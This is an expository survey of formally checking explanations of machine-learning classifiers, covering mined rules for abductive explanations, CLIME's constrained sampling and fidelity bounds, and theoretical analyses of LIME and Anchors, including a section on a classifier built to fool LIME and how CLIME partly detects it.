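If K stands for all the rules joined by "and", the solver now looks for a solution to

E ∧ M ∧ K ∧ (class ≠ c).

Every solution to this formula also solves the version without K, so the rules can remove counterexamples but never add any. An explanation that was sufficient without the rules therefore remains sufficient. K can come from any source, including an expert, and the model can be any kind the solver accepts.

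A small model from the paper shows how one rule can rescue an explanation. It is a decision list, a series of if-then rules in which the first match decides:

1. If the person is married, predict an income of at least $50,000.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict less than $50,000.
3. Otherwise, predict at least $50,000.

One man in the data is separated and has the relationship "not in family". The second line applies to him, so the model predicts less than $50,000. Suppose Anchors explains this with "male and not in family". The solver refutes it with a married man whose relationship is also "not in family", because the first line applies to him. The explanation is optimistic, and a repair would have to add "separated".

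Now we add the rule "if male and not in family, then separated", which holds in the six rows. The married man breaks this rule, so he no longer counts as a counterexample. Every man the rule allows who matches the explanation is separated, so the second line always applies. "Male and not in family" is now sufficient, and removing either feature would make it insufficient.

The same reasoning shows why rules tend to shorten explanations. A subset-minimal explanation is still sufficient after the rules are added, so the deletion procedure can start from it and can only remove features. The smallest explanation of a prediction therefore never gets longer.

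A fresh run that starts from the whole input has no such guarantee. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, describe a model that outputs the value of its last feature. Suppose there are nine features, all equal to 1, and a constraint makes the last feature 1 exactly when at least four of the others are. Without the constraint, the only abductive explanation is the last feature. With it, any four of the other eight features also force the output, which adds 70 explanations of four features each. If the deletion procedure tries to remove the last feature first, it ends with one of these longer explanations.

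Rules have the opposite effect on contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose change can alter the prediction. In the decision list, changing "separated" to "married" is enough to flip the prediction if every combination is possible. Under the rule, the man's relationship has to change as well. Yu and colleagues prove that adding rules never makes contrastive explanations smaller. In some of their experiments, the smallest one grew from one feature to 14. Without the rules, the solver had flipped the prediction with a one-feature change that no row of the training data supported.

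### LIME, SHAP and Anchors with and without the rules

Yu and colleagues used 24 public datasets. They cut numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions in total. For each version, they trained a decision list, a boosted tree model with 25 trees of depth 3 per class, and a small BNN with at most 64 neurons per layer. Average accuracy on held-out data was between 76% and 80% for the three kinds of model.

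The table gives the average percentage of explanations that were sufficient. For LIME and SHAP, an explanation consisted of the features whose weights supported the prediction.

| Explainer | Rules used | Decision lists | Boosted trees | BNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | no | 6.06% | 38.26% | 8.2% |
| LIME | yes | 31.06% | 60.63% | 47.88% |
| SHAP | no | 49.47% | 72.89% | 58.89% |
| SHAP | yes | 91.72% | 93.75% | 95.0% |
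| Anchors | no | 24.03% | 13.85% | 6.57% |
| Anchors | yes | 73.85% | 73.0% | 70.1% |

The figures without rules agree with the 2019 finding that most anchors for boosted trees are insufficient. If an explanation fails without the rules but passes with them, all its counterexamples break at least one rule. This was true of about two thirds of the anchors that failed on each kind of model. An objection in 2019 that the solver's counterexamples were unrealistic would therefore have been largely right. But between 26% and 30% of anchors still had a counterexample that broke none of the rules. LIME did much worse, and more than half of its explanations of BNNs were insufficient even with the rules.

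The results also varied between datasets. With the rules, SHAP scored above 80% on most datasets, Anchors above 60% and LIME above 40%. None of the three reached 100% on most of them.

SHAP's lead may come from longer explanations rather than a better choice of features. SHAP gives every feature a weight, and Yu and colleagues kept all the features that supported the prediction. A longer list is more likely to be sufficient. In 2019, by contrast, LIME was given a target length, so the two sets of LIME figures aren't directly comparable.

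Yu and colleagues used a solver to remove unnecessary features from the sufficient explanations, and found some in the vast majority of these explanations for all three explainers. They show this in scatter plots and do not give a percentage. Explanations had more unnecessary features with the rules than without them, because the rules make some previously needed features redundant. Many explanations that stopped being optimistic therefore became pessimistic rather than realistic.

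The change in the length of the smallest explanations shows roughly how many features the rules can make redundant. For BNNs on *adult*, the average length fell from 7.51 features to 3.00, and on *recidivism* from 7.01 to 4.01. For boosted trees on *lending*, which needed few features to begin with, it fell only from 1.99 to 1.80.

The next table gives the average time per explanation in milliseconds. The formal method produces abductive explanations.

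| Model | Formal, no rules | Formal, with rules | LIME | SHAP | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 2 | 1 | 3,755 | 42,555 | 3,800 |
| Boosted trees | 80 | 82 | 98 | 6 | 351 |
| BNNs | 196 | 152 | 15,607 | 183,058 | 11,384 |

The formal method was faster than LIME and Anchors on all three kinds of model, and the rules did not slow it down much. SHAP was faster than the formal method only on boosted trees, probably because it has a special algorithm for trees. The comparison slightly favors the formal method, because its times are averages over as many as 20 explanations of the same input and leave out the time for mining the rules, although each dataset needs that only once. The formal method's advantage on BNNs also depends on their small size.

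### When a rule excludes a possible input

A mined rule shows only that a combination is missing from the data, not that it is impossible. The rule in the decision list example, "if male and not in family, then separated", is based on a single row. It is false, because a man outside a family may also be divorced or never have married. Those exceptions do not make the explanation wrong, because the model makes the same prediction for them. But a married man who lives away from his family would also break the rule, and for him the explanation is wrong.

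In the loan model, the rule "anyone with a past default has a guarantor" makes "high income" a sufficient explanation, and the rule is safe to use if the lender enforces it. But the rule would also hold in the data if nobody with a past default and no guarantor had applied yet. The first such applicant with a high income would then be a counterexample to an explanation that the solver had proved using this rule.

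Yu and colleagues acknowledge that no mining method can guarantee rules that hold for all inputs. But in five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly mines rules from four fifths of the data and tests them on the rest, their rules averaged 99.08% accuracy.

This accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it was measured over all held-out rows, including those to which a rule doesn't apply, so a rule about widowed farmers will look accurate in any dataset with few widowed farmers. Second, the entailment check uses all the rules at once, so the guarantee depends on the share of new inputs that satisfy every rule, which the average accuracy of single rules doesn't determine. If there are 1,000 rules and 1% of rows break each one, the average row breaks ten. The violations could all fall on the same 1% of rows, or be spread so widely that hardly any row satisfies every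 rule.

If the input being explained breaks a rule, the full list of its values contradicts K, so the solver finds no counterexample for any class and the check passes without proving anything. The theorems about shorter explanations avoid this by assuming that the explained input satisfies the rules, which a program can easily test before it starts.

Yu and colleagues propose testing the rules on held-out data and discarding any that are not accurate enough. They also propose telling the user which rules an explanation relies on. Their program first checks whether the explanation is sufficient without any rules. If it isn't, the program tries removing each rule in turn and keeps only those the explanation needs. The user of the decision list would see "if male and not in family, then separated" next to the explanation and could reject it. Users can therefore inspect the rules on which the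 guarantee depends, but they have to know the subject well enough to judge them, and finding these rules takes about one solver query per rule.

Yu and colleagues limited rule length for efficiency, but the limit also guards against excluding every input that is missing from the training data. Each such input contains some combination of values that no training row has, so a program that kept every rule consistent with the data, however long, would exclude them all. The solver would then search only the training rows, and "sufficient" would mean only that no training row contradicts the explanation.

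Cooper and Amgoud study this extreme case because testing an explanation takes only one pass through the data. The model can also be a black box. However, explanations of different predictions can conflict. Suppose a sample contains no platypus. "Gives milk" may then explain why a mouse is classified as a mammal, and "lays eggs" why an eagle is not. A platypus matches both explanations, so at least one must be wrong. Explanations that hold for all possible inputs cannot conflict in this way.

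Short explanations are poor evidence that the rules are good, since false rules shorten explanations too. This caveat applies to *Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (2025). In that paper, Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues mined rules without exceptions for decision trees and random forests. Explanations became more than 96% shorter in the most extreme cases, depending on how many rules they extracted. Like Yu and colleagues, they let users reject rules they don't trust. They also use some of the rules to correct the model, which slightly improved the accuracy of random forests on 12 of 13 datasets. The explanations then describe the corrected model, so they don't help someone who wants to understand a decision the original model made.

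Audemard and colleagues also address the extra computation that constraints require. Finding a subset-minimal explanation for a single decision tree is easy without constraints but NP-hard with them. Their program therefore draws conclusions from the rules only by unit propagation, which means that when all but one of the alternatives in a rule are ruled out, it infers the last one. It cannot, for example, derive "not b" from "a or not b" and "not a or not b". The missed conclusions can make an explanation longer than necessary but never insufficient under the rules, and the computation takes polynomial time.

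Some constraints carry no risk. If a tree tests whether a person is over 25 and whether the person is over 60, passing the second test implies passing the first. The software library PyXAI can apply such constraints automatically, and PyXAI's *Theories* also describes knowledge supplied by experts. Separating these constraints from mined rules would show a user which part of a guarantee depends on the sample.

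### Explanations that name a feature the model ignores

Even a true rule can produce a misleading explanation. Suppose a model uses only sex, predicting a high income for every man and a low income for every woman. Without rules, the only abductive explanation of the prediction for a husband is "male". With the rule "every husband is male", "husband" is also sufficient and subset-minimal. An auditor who read only that explanation would not learn that the prediction depends on sex.

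Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous. They accept a sufficient explanation only if no other sufficient explanation covers all the same possible inputs and more. "Male" covers all husbands and many other men, so it replaces "husband". In the example with nine features, the last feature covers more inputs than any four of the others, so this rule removes the 70 additional explanations.

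This makes the computation harder, because deciding whether a sufficient explanation passes the coverage test is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above an ordinary entailment check. A precaution that takes less computation is to exclude features that the model never uses, as XPlainer does before it starts deleting. That would remove "husband" here, but it doesn't help if the model uses both features. Cooper and Amgoud give the example of a model that outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "pregnant" is a sufficient explanation and the model uses that feature, but the prediction would have been the same for any woman.

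## LIME with constrained sampling and measured fidelity

Yu and colleagues applied their rules to explanations that LIME had already produced. CLIME, a variant of LIME, uses such rules earlier, to control which perturbed inputs LIME learns from. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) present it in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black-Box ML Models*. The user writes a logical constraint that defines a region of inputs. CLIME draws samples from that region and fits LIME's usual linear model to them. It can then estimate how often the linear model and the classifier agree in the region, with a bound on the error of the estimate. Like LIME, it needs only the classifier's outputs, so the classifier can be a neural network of any size. (Romero Morales (2025), in *Collective LIME*, uses the same abbreviation for a different method.)

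### Faults in LIME's samples

LIME perturbs each feature independently, so its samples can combine values that never occur together. It also produces few samples close to the input. With 20 features, each changed with probability one half, only about one sample in 5,000 differs from the original in two features or fewer. LIME gives nearby samples more weight, but this doesn't help much when there are so few.

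LIME's samples are random, so a second run can give a different explanation of the same prediction. LIME also gives no error bound for fidelity. A fidelity score from ten samples is much less reliable than one from 10,000, but a reader can't tell from the score alone how many samples were used.

CLIME controls where the samples come from and bounds the error in the fidelity estimate. It does less to limit variation between runs, because its samples are still random and no theorem bounds how much a weight can change from one run to the next.

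### Sampling from a region the user defines

The constraint is a Boolean formula φ over the true/false features that LIME uses to describe an input. For a text, φ might require every sample to keep at least k of the original words, which excludes nearly empty texts. For a table, it might exclude impossible records. Shrotri and colleagues use a dataset of bank clients, where the model predicts whether a client will open a term deposit. Deutch and Frost, who had earlier used constraints to find small changes that alter a prediction, proposed four for this dataset. One requires students to be unmarried and under 35. Another requires the time since the last contact to be undefined exactly when the bank has never contacted the client.

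A uniform sampler draws every solution of φ with the same probability, 1/#φ, where #φ is the number of solutions. An almost-uniform sampler may deviate from this by a factor of 1 + ε:

1 / ((1 + ε) · #φ) ≤ P(a given solution) ≤ (1 + ε) / #φ.

If φ has 1,000 solutions and ε is 0.1, each solution has a probability between 0.00091 and 0.0011 of being drawn. CLIME can use WAPS, which samples exactly uniformly, or UniGen3, which samples almost uniformly. UniGen3 relies on random XOR constraints, as does the approximate counter that Narodytska and colleagues used for BNNs. Both samplers can draw from a region so small that random perturbations would almost never fall inside it.

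The sampler guarantees that every sample satisfies φ and that no solution is heavily over-represented. It doesn't guarantee realistic samples, because it is about as likely to draw a rare but possible record as a common one. Shrotri and colleagues describe weighted sampling as a straightforward extension. *POMELO*, by Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, uses generative AI to produce realistic perturbations for LIME, so the user doesn't have to specify which inputs are possible.

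### Fidelity with an error bound

CLIME defines the fidelity ρ of a linear model g to a classifier f as the share of the region on which they choose the same class:

ρ = (number of solutions of φ on which f and g agree) / #φ.

The model and its linear fit both predict the class in question when their output is at least 0.5. In the loan example, the linear fit that weights all eight applications equally has coefficients of 0.75 for high income, 0.25 for no default and −0.25 for no guarantor. It agrees with the model on seven applications, so its fidelity is 7/8. The exception is the high-income applicant with a past default and no guarantor, whose score of exactly 0.5 counts as an approval, while the model rejects the application. If φ excludes applicants with a default and no guarantor, six applications remain. A new fit to these gives income a weight of 1 and the other two features a weight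 of 0, and its fidelity is 1.

Real regions have too many solutions to list, so CLIME computes an estimate ρ̂ from samples. The estimate should satisfy

P( (1 − ε)ρ ≤ ρ̂ ≤ (1 + ε)ρ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The allowed error is a percentage of ρ, which makes a low fidelity expensive to estimate. *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) puts the number of samples needed for such a guarantee at roughly 2 ln(2/δ)/(ε²ρ). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 820 samples if the fidelity is 0.9 and about 74,000 if it is 0.01. But nobody needs an accurate score for an explanation that is clearly bad. CLIME therefore starts by testing whether the fidelity reaches a threshold γ that the user chooses. The test takes N samples, where

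N = ln(1/δ) / (2ν²), with ν = min( ε + ε²/2 − γε/2, (ε − γε/2) / (1 + ε/2) ).

For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.8, the two expressions in the minimum are 0.065 and 0.057, so N is 459 samples. If f and g agree on at most 80% of these samples, CLIME reports failure and stops.

Otherwise, it computes the estimate with an adapted version of an algorithm by Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross. The original algorithm first makes rough estimates of the mean and the variance, and uses them to decide how many samples the final estimate needs. CLIME sets the tolerances for this stage to 0.4ε, or 4% in this example, so that the sampler's unevenness and the estimate's error together stay within 10%. With the original algorithm's constants, listed in *Principled Network Reliability Approximation* (2018), a true fidelity of 0.95 requires about 3,800 further samples, of which 1,300 go into the final estimate. CLIME's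 version may need a somewhat different number.

Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and would need fewer samples here. Once the threshold test has made a fidelity below 0.7 unlikely, the inequality gives the same 4% tolerance with about 2,400 uniform samples. The adaptive algorithm needs fewer samples when the user wants more accuracy. With ε = 0.01 and a true fidelity of 0.99, it needs about 36,000, compared with about 185,000 for Hoeffding's inequality.

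Shrotri and colleagues prove that, with the two steps combined, CLIME reports failure with probability at least 1 − δ if ρ is at most γ − ε. If ρ is at least γ + ε, then with high probability it returns an estimate that meets the stated tolerance and confidence. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, these guarantees cover fidelities of at most 0.7 or at least 0.9. Between those values, CLIME may do either. The user has to choose γ and ε together, because with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 an estimate would be guaranteed only for a linear model that is never wrong.

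To measure speed, Shrotri and colleagues ran the estimator on 150 formulas from the 2019 study by Narodytska and colleagues, each of which encodes an anchor for a BNN. The estimator was on average 7.5 times faster than approximate model counting (geometric mean), and it scaled better as the tolerance and confidence became stricter. Both methods offered the same probabilistic guarantee, but the counter needs the network as a formula, while the estimator only has to run it. These BNNs were the only neural networks in the experiments and were used only to time the estimator on anchors, so the experiments did not test LIME explanations of a neural network.

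### Narrowing the region on two datasets

For one client in the bank dataset, CLIME without constraints listed five features: call duration, housing loan, number of earlier contacts, time since the last contact, and outcome of the previous campaign. The last three overlap, since all of them show whether the bank had contacted the client before. With the four constraints, CLIME kept only one of these three, the time since the last contact, and added the current campaign and personal loan features. The two explanations had fidelities of 0.91 and 0.90, and Shrotri and colleagues treat them as equally good. Since the explanations differ in two of their five features, fidelity cannot show which features mattered.

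Shrotri and colleagues consider a fidelity of about 0.9 low and suggest narrowing the region until fidelity rises. They tested this on random forests, training ten on each dataset. The forests averaged 90% accuracy on the bank data and 83% on *adult*. Each figure in the table is an average over these ten models and 100 explained inputs.

| Dataset | Region | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| bank | all combinations | 0.90 |
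| bank | combinations that satisfy the four constraints | 0.89 |
| bank | the same, but only clients with no earlier contact | 0.98 |
| adult | men without a college degree | 0.68 |
| adult | the same, but only with capital gains and losses unknown | 0.98 |

The four constraints alone did not make the linear model more faithful. Excluding impossible records can make an explanation more relevant, but the classifier may be just as hard to approximate on the records that remain. The large improvements came from restricting the region to a particular group of people.

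This restriction also changed the explanations. For clients the bank had never contacted before, the three features about earlier contacts have fixed values, so they can't affect a prediction within the region. CLIME never listed them there, and most often chose age, type of contact, call duration, personal loan and month. Without constraints, the three fixed features were among the five it chose most often, although they are of little use to someone asking only about these clients.

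A fidelity of 0.98 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 98% of the inputs in a region receive the same prediction, a linear model that ignores every feature and always gives that prediction also has a fidelity of 0.98. The forests may well have predicted a low income for almost all men without a degree whose capital gains and losses were unknown. It would be useful to know the fidelity of a constant prediction in the same region, since only the improvement over that baseline reflects what the features contribute.

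A user can also raise the fidelity to 1 by shrinking the region to a single input, so the score should be reported with a description of the region, just as an anchor's precision should be reported with its coverage. Repeated narrowing weakens the statistical guarantee too, because the failure probability δ applies to a single estimate. With δ = 0.05, someone who tries ten regions could have about a 40% chance that at least one estimate misses its tolerance, if the errors are independent. A smaller δ solves this with few extra samples, because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

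CLIME fits the linear model with LIME's distance weights, so errors near the explained input matter more, but its fidelity score counts every solution of φ equally. A linear model that is accurate near the input can therefore score badly over a wide region. Fidelity also compares only the predicted classes, so the linear model can have perfect fidelity even when its probabilities differ greatly from those of the model it explains.

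### A classifier built to deceive LIME

An explanation with high fidelity can still hide the real reason for a prediction. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built a classifier with a detector trained to recognise artificial inputs. The classifier decides by a sensitive feature, such as race, when an input looks real, and by a harmless feature when it looks artificial. Since the detector flags almost all of LIME's samples as artificial, LIME attributes the predictions to the harmless feature.

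A linear model with that one feature would agree with the classifier on nearly every sample, so an accurate fidelity estimate over LIME's samples would only make the explanation look more trustworthy. Shrotri and colleagues acknowledge that measuring fidelity is not enough to detect this attack. The estimate is correct for the region LIME samples, but real people are outside that region.

CLIME can choose samples that the detector is likely to misclassify as real data. Shrotri and colleagues took the three nearest neighbours of the explained input and constrained the samples to inputs that differ from each neighbour in at most h features. They generated 200 explanations for various values of h and recorded which feature ranked first.

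On the *recidivism* data, race ranked first in 60% of the explanations at h = 2. From h = 5 upwards, the harmless feature ranked first almost every time. LIME ranked the harmless feature first in all 200 explanations. For a classifier without the hidden switch, the ranking hardly changed with h. A user who doesn't know which feature to suspect could therefore vary h and treat a sudden change in the top feature as a warning, although a classifier without a hidden switch can also behave differently near an input and far from it.

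The test doesn't rule out that a classifier is concealing bias. Race did not rank first in 40% of the explanations even at h = 2, and a better detector might recognise the nearby samples too. Shrotri and colleagues concede that more sophisticated attacks may be possible.

### What a list of weights claims

A single input can refute an anchor that we read as a strict rule, as the toad did with the rule for the pit viper, but it can't refute a LIME explanation, because LIME only minimises an average error.

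A checker therefore has to turn the weights into a claim first, and the verdict depends on the choice. The loan model's three weights can lead to quite different results:

- If the explanation is the feature with the largest weight, it is "high income", which is insufficient.
- If it is every feature that supports approval, as in the tests by Yu and colleagues, it is "high income and no default", which is sufficient and subset-minimal.
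- If it is the linear model itself, its fidelity over the eight applications is 0.875.

For the feature-set readings, the checker must choose how many features count. For the fidelity reading, the checker must choose a region and a cut-off between the classes. LIME's weights don't determine any of these choices, so a failed check may be due to the checker's interpretation as much as to LIME. An anchor requires less interpretation because its conditions already specify which inputs it covers and which prediction they should receive.

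Fidelity and precision are not interchangeable. A linear model that uses only "high income" also has a fidelity of 0.875, but the rule "high income" has a precision of only 0.75. Fidelity is higher because it also counts the four low-income applications, all of which the linear model gets right. Even a fidelity of 0.98 would not show that the listed features force the prediction, since the exceptions could be applicants who share those features.

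Conversely, a feature can force a prediction that no linear model explains well. Suppose a lender approves everyone who has property, and approves others only if they have exactly one of two other qualifications. "Has property" is then a sufficient explanation for approving an applicant who has it. But no linear model can agree with the lender on all eight combinations of the three features, because among applicants without property it would have to approve those with exactly one qualification and refuse those with both or neither.

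CLIME's guarantee would still hold in this example. CLIME would either accurately estimate how often the linear model is wrong or report that the fidelity is too low. The user would then have to choose a narrower region or a different kind of surrogate, such as a small decision tree. Neither the estimate nor the report would show whether the weights are stable, which is a question for the mathematical theory of LIME's coefficients.

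## What can be proved from queries to a black box

Suppose a program draws 1,000 random inputs that match an explanation, and the model gives all of them the explained prediction. If the model gave a different prediction on more than 0.3% of matching inputs, this result would have a probability below 5%. The test therefore establishes with 95% confidence that the explanation fails on at most 0.3% of matching inputs. But if the explanation leaves 30 yes/no features free and all combinations are equally likely, 2³⁰ inputs match it, and a 0.3% failure rate would still allow about 3.2 million counterexamples.

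Drawing more random samples doesn't turn this into a proof. To rule out a single counterexample with the same confidence, the program would need about 3.2 billion samples, three times the number of inputs, so querying every input once would take fewer queries. A model can give the same prediction on every input but one, and a program that never queries that input can't detect the exception. Cooper and Amgoud therefore describe exhaustive search as the only way to test whether features are sufficient when the model is a black box.

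Knowing something about the model can change this. If the lender guarantees that a high income, a clean record and a guarantor never count against an applicant, one query settles whether "high income" forces approval. The query tests the worst case, a high-income applicant with a past default and no guarantor. The model refuses that applicant, so high income does not force approval. Without such knowledge, theorists have either studied LIME and Anchors on models simple enough that the right answer is known, or designed new algorithms whose explanations hold for most inputs.

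### Anchors on text

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed which words Anchors returns for simple text classifiers. Because its search is hard to analyse, they replaced it with an exhaustive one. Exhaustive Anchors considers every set of words in the text and keeps those with a precision of at least 1 − ε, where ε is 0.05 by default. It then picks the shortest of these, breaking ties by highest precision.

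The analysis follows the released program in how it perturbs a text, which differs from the 2018 paper. By default, the program doesn't insert similar words. It replaces each word outside the anchor, independently and with probability 1/2, with a placeholder for an unknown word. Lopardo and colleagues also assume that the classifier represents a text by TF-IDF, a list with one number per word. The number for word j is m_j · v_j, where m_j is how often the word occurs in the text and

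v_j = ln((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1.

N is the number of documents in a reference collection and N_j is the number that contain the word, so rare words get more weight. Word order has no effect and the placeholder isn't in the collection, so replacing a word with the placeholder has the same effect as deleting it.

Under these assumptions, words that the classifier ignores never appear in the output of exhaustive Anchors. Dropping such a word from an anchor makes it shorter and leaves its precision unchanged, so the algorithm never selects the longer anchor. This argument holds only when precisions are exact. When they are estimated from samples, adding an ignored word can raise an anchor's estimated precision above the threshold by chance, and Lopardo and colleagues report that the property fails for the released program.

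Anchors can also omit a word that matters. Consider a classifier that calls a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If a word occurs m times outside the anchor, at least one copy survives the deletions with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, which is 0.938 for four copies and 0.969 for five. In a review with five copies of "very" and one of "good", the anchor "good" therefore has a precision of 0.969, and exhaustive Anchors drops "very". Over 100 runs, the released program also dropped "very" with high probability when its count rose from four to five. The anchor "good" meets the definition, but any review with "good" and without "very" is a counterexample to the rule that "good" guarantees a positive label. LIME deletes all copies of a word together, so repeating a word can't have this effect.

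Lopardo and colleagues also prove that exhaustive Anchors tolerates small errors in its precision estimates. With n samples for every anchor of a text with b words, all the estimates are within δ of the true precision with probability at least

1 − 2ᵇ⁺¹ · e^(−2nδ²).

The search returns the same anchor as with exact precisions if δ is below ε/4, the best anchor is clearly more precise than its rivals of equal length, and the search uses a slightly stricter threshold. For a text of 50 words, this would take about 123,000 samples for each of 2⁵⁰ anchors at 95% confidence, which is infeasible. The link between the theorems and the released program therefore rests on experiments, in which the two gave very similar anchors on the texts that Lopardo and colleagues tried.

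For linear classifiers, which add up λ_j · m_j · v_j over all words and compare the total with a threshold, Anchors has been shown to take the words with the largest λ_j · v_j first. The proof approximates an anchor's precision with a normal distribution. For a text with d different words, the error is at most 7.15/√d multiplied by further factors of at least 1. Even if all these factors were 1, the bound would drop below 0.05 only for texts with more than 20,000 different words. In the accompanying experiments, the error was much smaller than the bound, including on short texts.

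No theorem covers neural networks. Lopardo and colleagues reasoned that a network is roughly linear near the explained text, so its partial derivatives, which measure how strongly the output responds to each word, should take the place of λ_j. To test this, they compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. The table gives the average overlap, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in at least one. "Uncertain" means the model called the text positive with a probability below 0.75. A dash means they gave no figure.

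| Model | Restaurants, all | Restaurants, uncertain | Yelp, all | Yelp, uncertain | IMDB, all | IMDB, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| network, 3 layers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| network, 10 layers | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| network, 20 layers | 0.73 | – | 0.60 | – | 0.63 | 0.74 |

The overlap is lower over all texts because the models were confident about many of them. When a model is confident, many short anchors pass the threshold, and the released program picks one more or less at random instead of choosing the most precise one. A user who sees a single anchor for a confident prediction can't tell that another run might have returned different words.

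### What LIME's weights measure

LIME's weights also depend on settings unrelated to the model. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) works out the weights for tables of numerical data. On such tables, LIME divides each feature's range into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the data. To perturb an input x, it picks a random bin for each feature and then a random value within that bin. The linear surrogate's only input for each feature is 1 if the new value is in the same bin as x's value and 0 otherwise.

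Suppose the model is itself linear, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b. As the number of samples grows, LIME's weight for feature j approaches a value that simplifies to

a_j · (average of x_j inside the bin − average of x_j outside it),

where samples close to x count for more in both averages. This is partly good news, since the weight is proportional to a_j and a feature the model doesn't use gets a weight of zero. But the difference in brackets can also be zero, and then an important feature vanishes. Garreau and von Luxburg tried the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that it ignores. With a bandwidth ν of 1 (ν plays the same role as σ in LIME's original formula), the two weights were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model relies equally on both features. With ν = 0.53, the second weight was close to zero.

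That theorem assumes normally distributed data and a distance between the actual values, but the released program compares only bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) removed both assumptions. With the program's weighting, the bandwidth no longer affects the weights of a linear model, but the number of bins still does. For example, a feature might be spread evenly between −10 and 10 and have a value of 1 in the input being explained.

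| Number of bins | Bin that contains 1 | Average inside | Average outside | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 · a_j |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an experiment with data of this kind and ten features, going from four bins to five moved all ten weights close to zero. A jump from 3.33 to 0 is hard to defend when the model and the input stay the same. A small weight is itself defensible for a value near the average, which barely changes the output. SHAP multiplies a_j by the distance from the average, so it would give this feature a weight of 1 · a_j.

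The bins cause this. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without bins recovers the coefficients of a linear model in the limit of many samples. LIME also uses no bins on text. For a linear model on TF-IDF values, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME gives each word a weight of about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value. Since the factor is nearly the same for all words, LIME ranks them correctly. The prediction matched 100 runs with default settings on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words.

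The second analysis of tables also gives a formula for any model with bounded outputs, including neural networks. When the bandwidth is large, it reduces to

weight of feature j = average output when feature j stays in its bin − average output when it leaves.

The default bandwidth is fairly large, at √(0.75d) for d features. A copy in which every feature has left its bin still gets e^(−2/3), or 51%, of the weight of a copy in which none has. With default settings, LIME's explanations of tabular data are therefore only slightly local.

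The general formula also implies that two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, even if the model treats them differently. A small change that moves an input across the edge of a bin can alter the explanation completely. For non-linear models, the explanation again depends on the bandwidth. On a wine dataset, one feature's weight changed from positive to negative as Garreau and von Luxburg varied the bandwidth.

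They prove that LIME's weights converge as the number of samples grows, so two runs with enough samples should give nearly the same weights. For ten features, four bins, outputs between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1 with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10²⁰ samples. LIME uses 5,000. In their experiments with 10 and 20 features, 5,000 samples were enough for the weights from 100 runs to cluster around the predicted values. The bound is evidently much higher than necessary, so the theorem can't certify that an actual run is stable. The theorem also covers only continuous features and leaves out the step in which LIME selects K features, so a list of the "top five" may still change between runs if two weights are close.

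### Short explanations from a bounded number of queries

In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) designed an algorithm whose explanations are provably short and precise. It works for any model f with d yes/no features, under a uniform distribution. Their bound depends on C(f), the size of an input's smallest sufficient explanation, averaged over all inputs. In the loan model, "low income" is enough to explain the refusals of the four low-income applicants, and the other four decisions need two features each, so C(f) is 1.5.

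For at least a 1 − δ fraction of inputs, the algorithm returns an explanation with precision at least 1 − ε. The explanation's size is at most polynomial in C(f), 1/ε and 1/δ, regardless of the number of features d. The number of queries is at most polynomial in those three quantities and d.

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee, for every input, an explanation that has a given precision and is close to the smallest possible size. Blanc and colleagues avoid this obstacle because δ allows their algorithm to fail on some inputs, and because they compare the size of its explanations with the average C(f) instead of the smallest explanation for each input.

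Like Anchors, the algorithm adds one feature at a time, but it chooses by noise sensitivity instead of precision. To measure noise sensitivity, it repeatedly draws a random input, redraws each feature with a small probability p, and records how often the prediction changes. It then estimates how much fixing each feature would reduce noise sensitivity, adds the feature with the largest reduction, fixes it at its value in x, and repeats. Finally, it checks the precision with fresh samples and reports failure if the precision is too low.

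The difference shows in a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two particular features is 1 and ignores the rest. Fixing either a relevant or an irrelevant feature leaves the precision at 0.5, so Anchors may add all d − 2 irrelevant features. With p = 0.1, each feature flips with probability 0.05, and the prediction changes when exactly one of the two relevant features flips, with probability 2 · 0.05 · 0.95 = 0.095. Fixing one of them lowers this to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 0.095. The new algorithm therefore picks one relevant feature and then the other.

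Together, these choices form a decision tree that approximates the model. The tree may be far too large to write down, but explaining an input requires only the path it follows. To bound the length of this path, Blanc and colleagues use a theorem by Clifford Smyth, which guarantees an approximating tree whose depth is at most proportional to C(f)² divided by the ninth power of the permitted error. That error has to be about εδ. With ε = δ = 0.1, the ninth power alone contributes a factor of 10¹⁸, and the algorithm's own tree may have to be deeper still. The bound therefore exceeds the number of features in any real dataset, so it is no practical limit on the length of a particular explanation. But it proves that explanations need not grow with the number of features, and the algorithm may find explanations much shorter than the bound.

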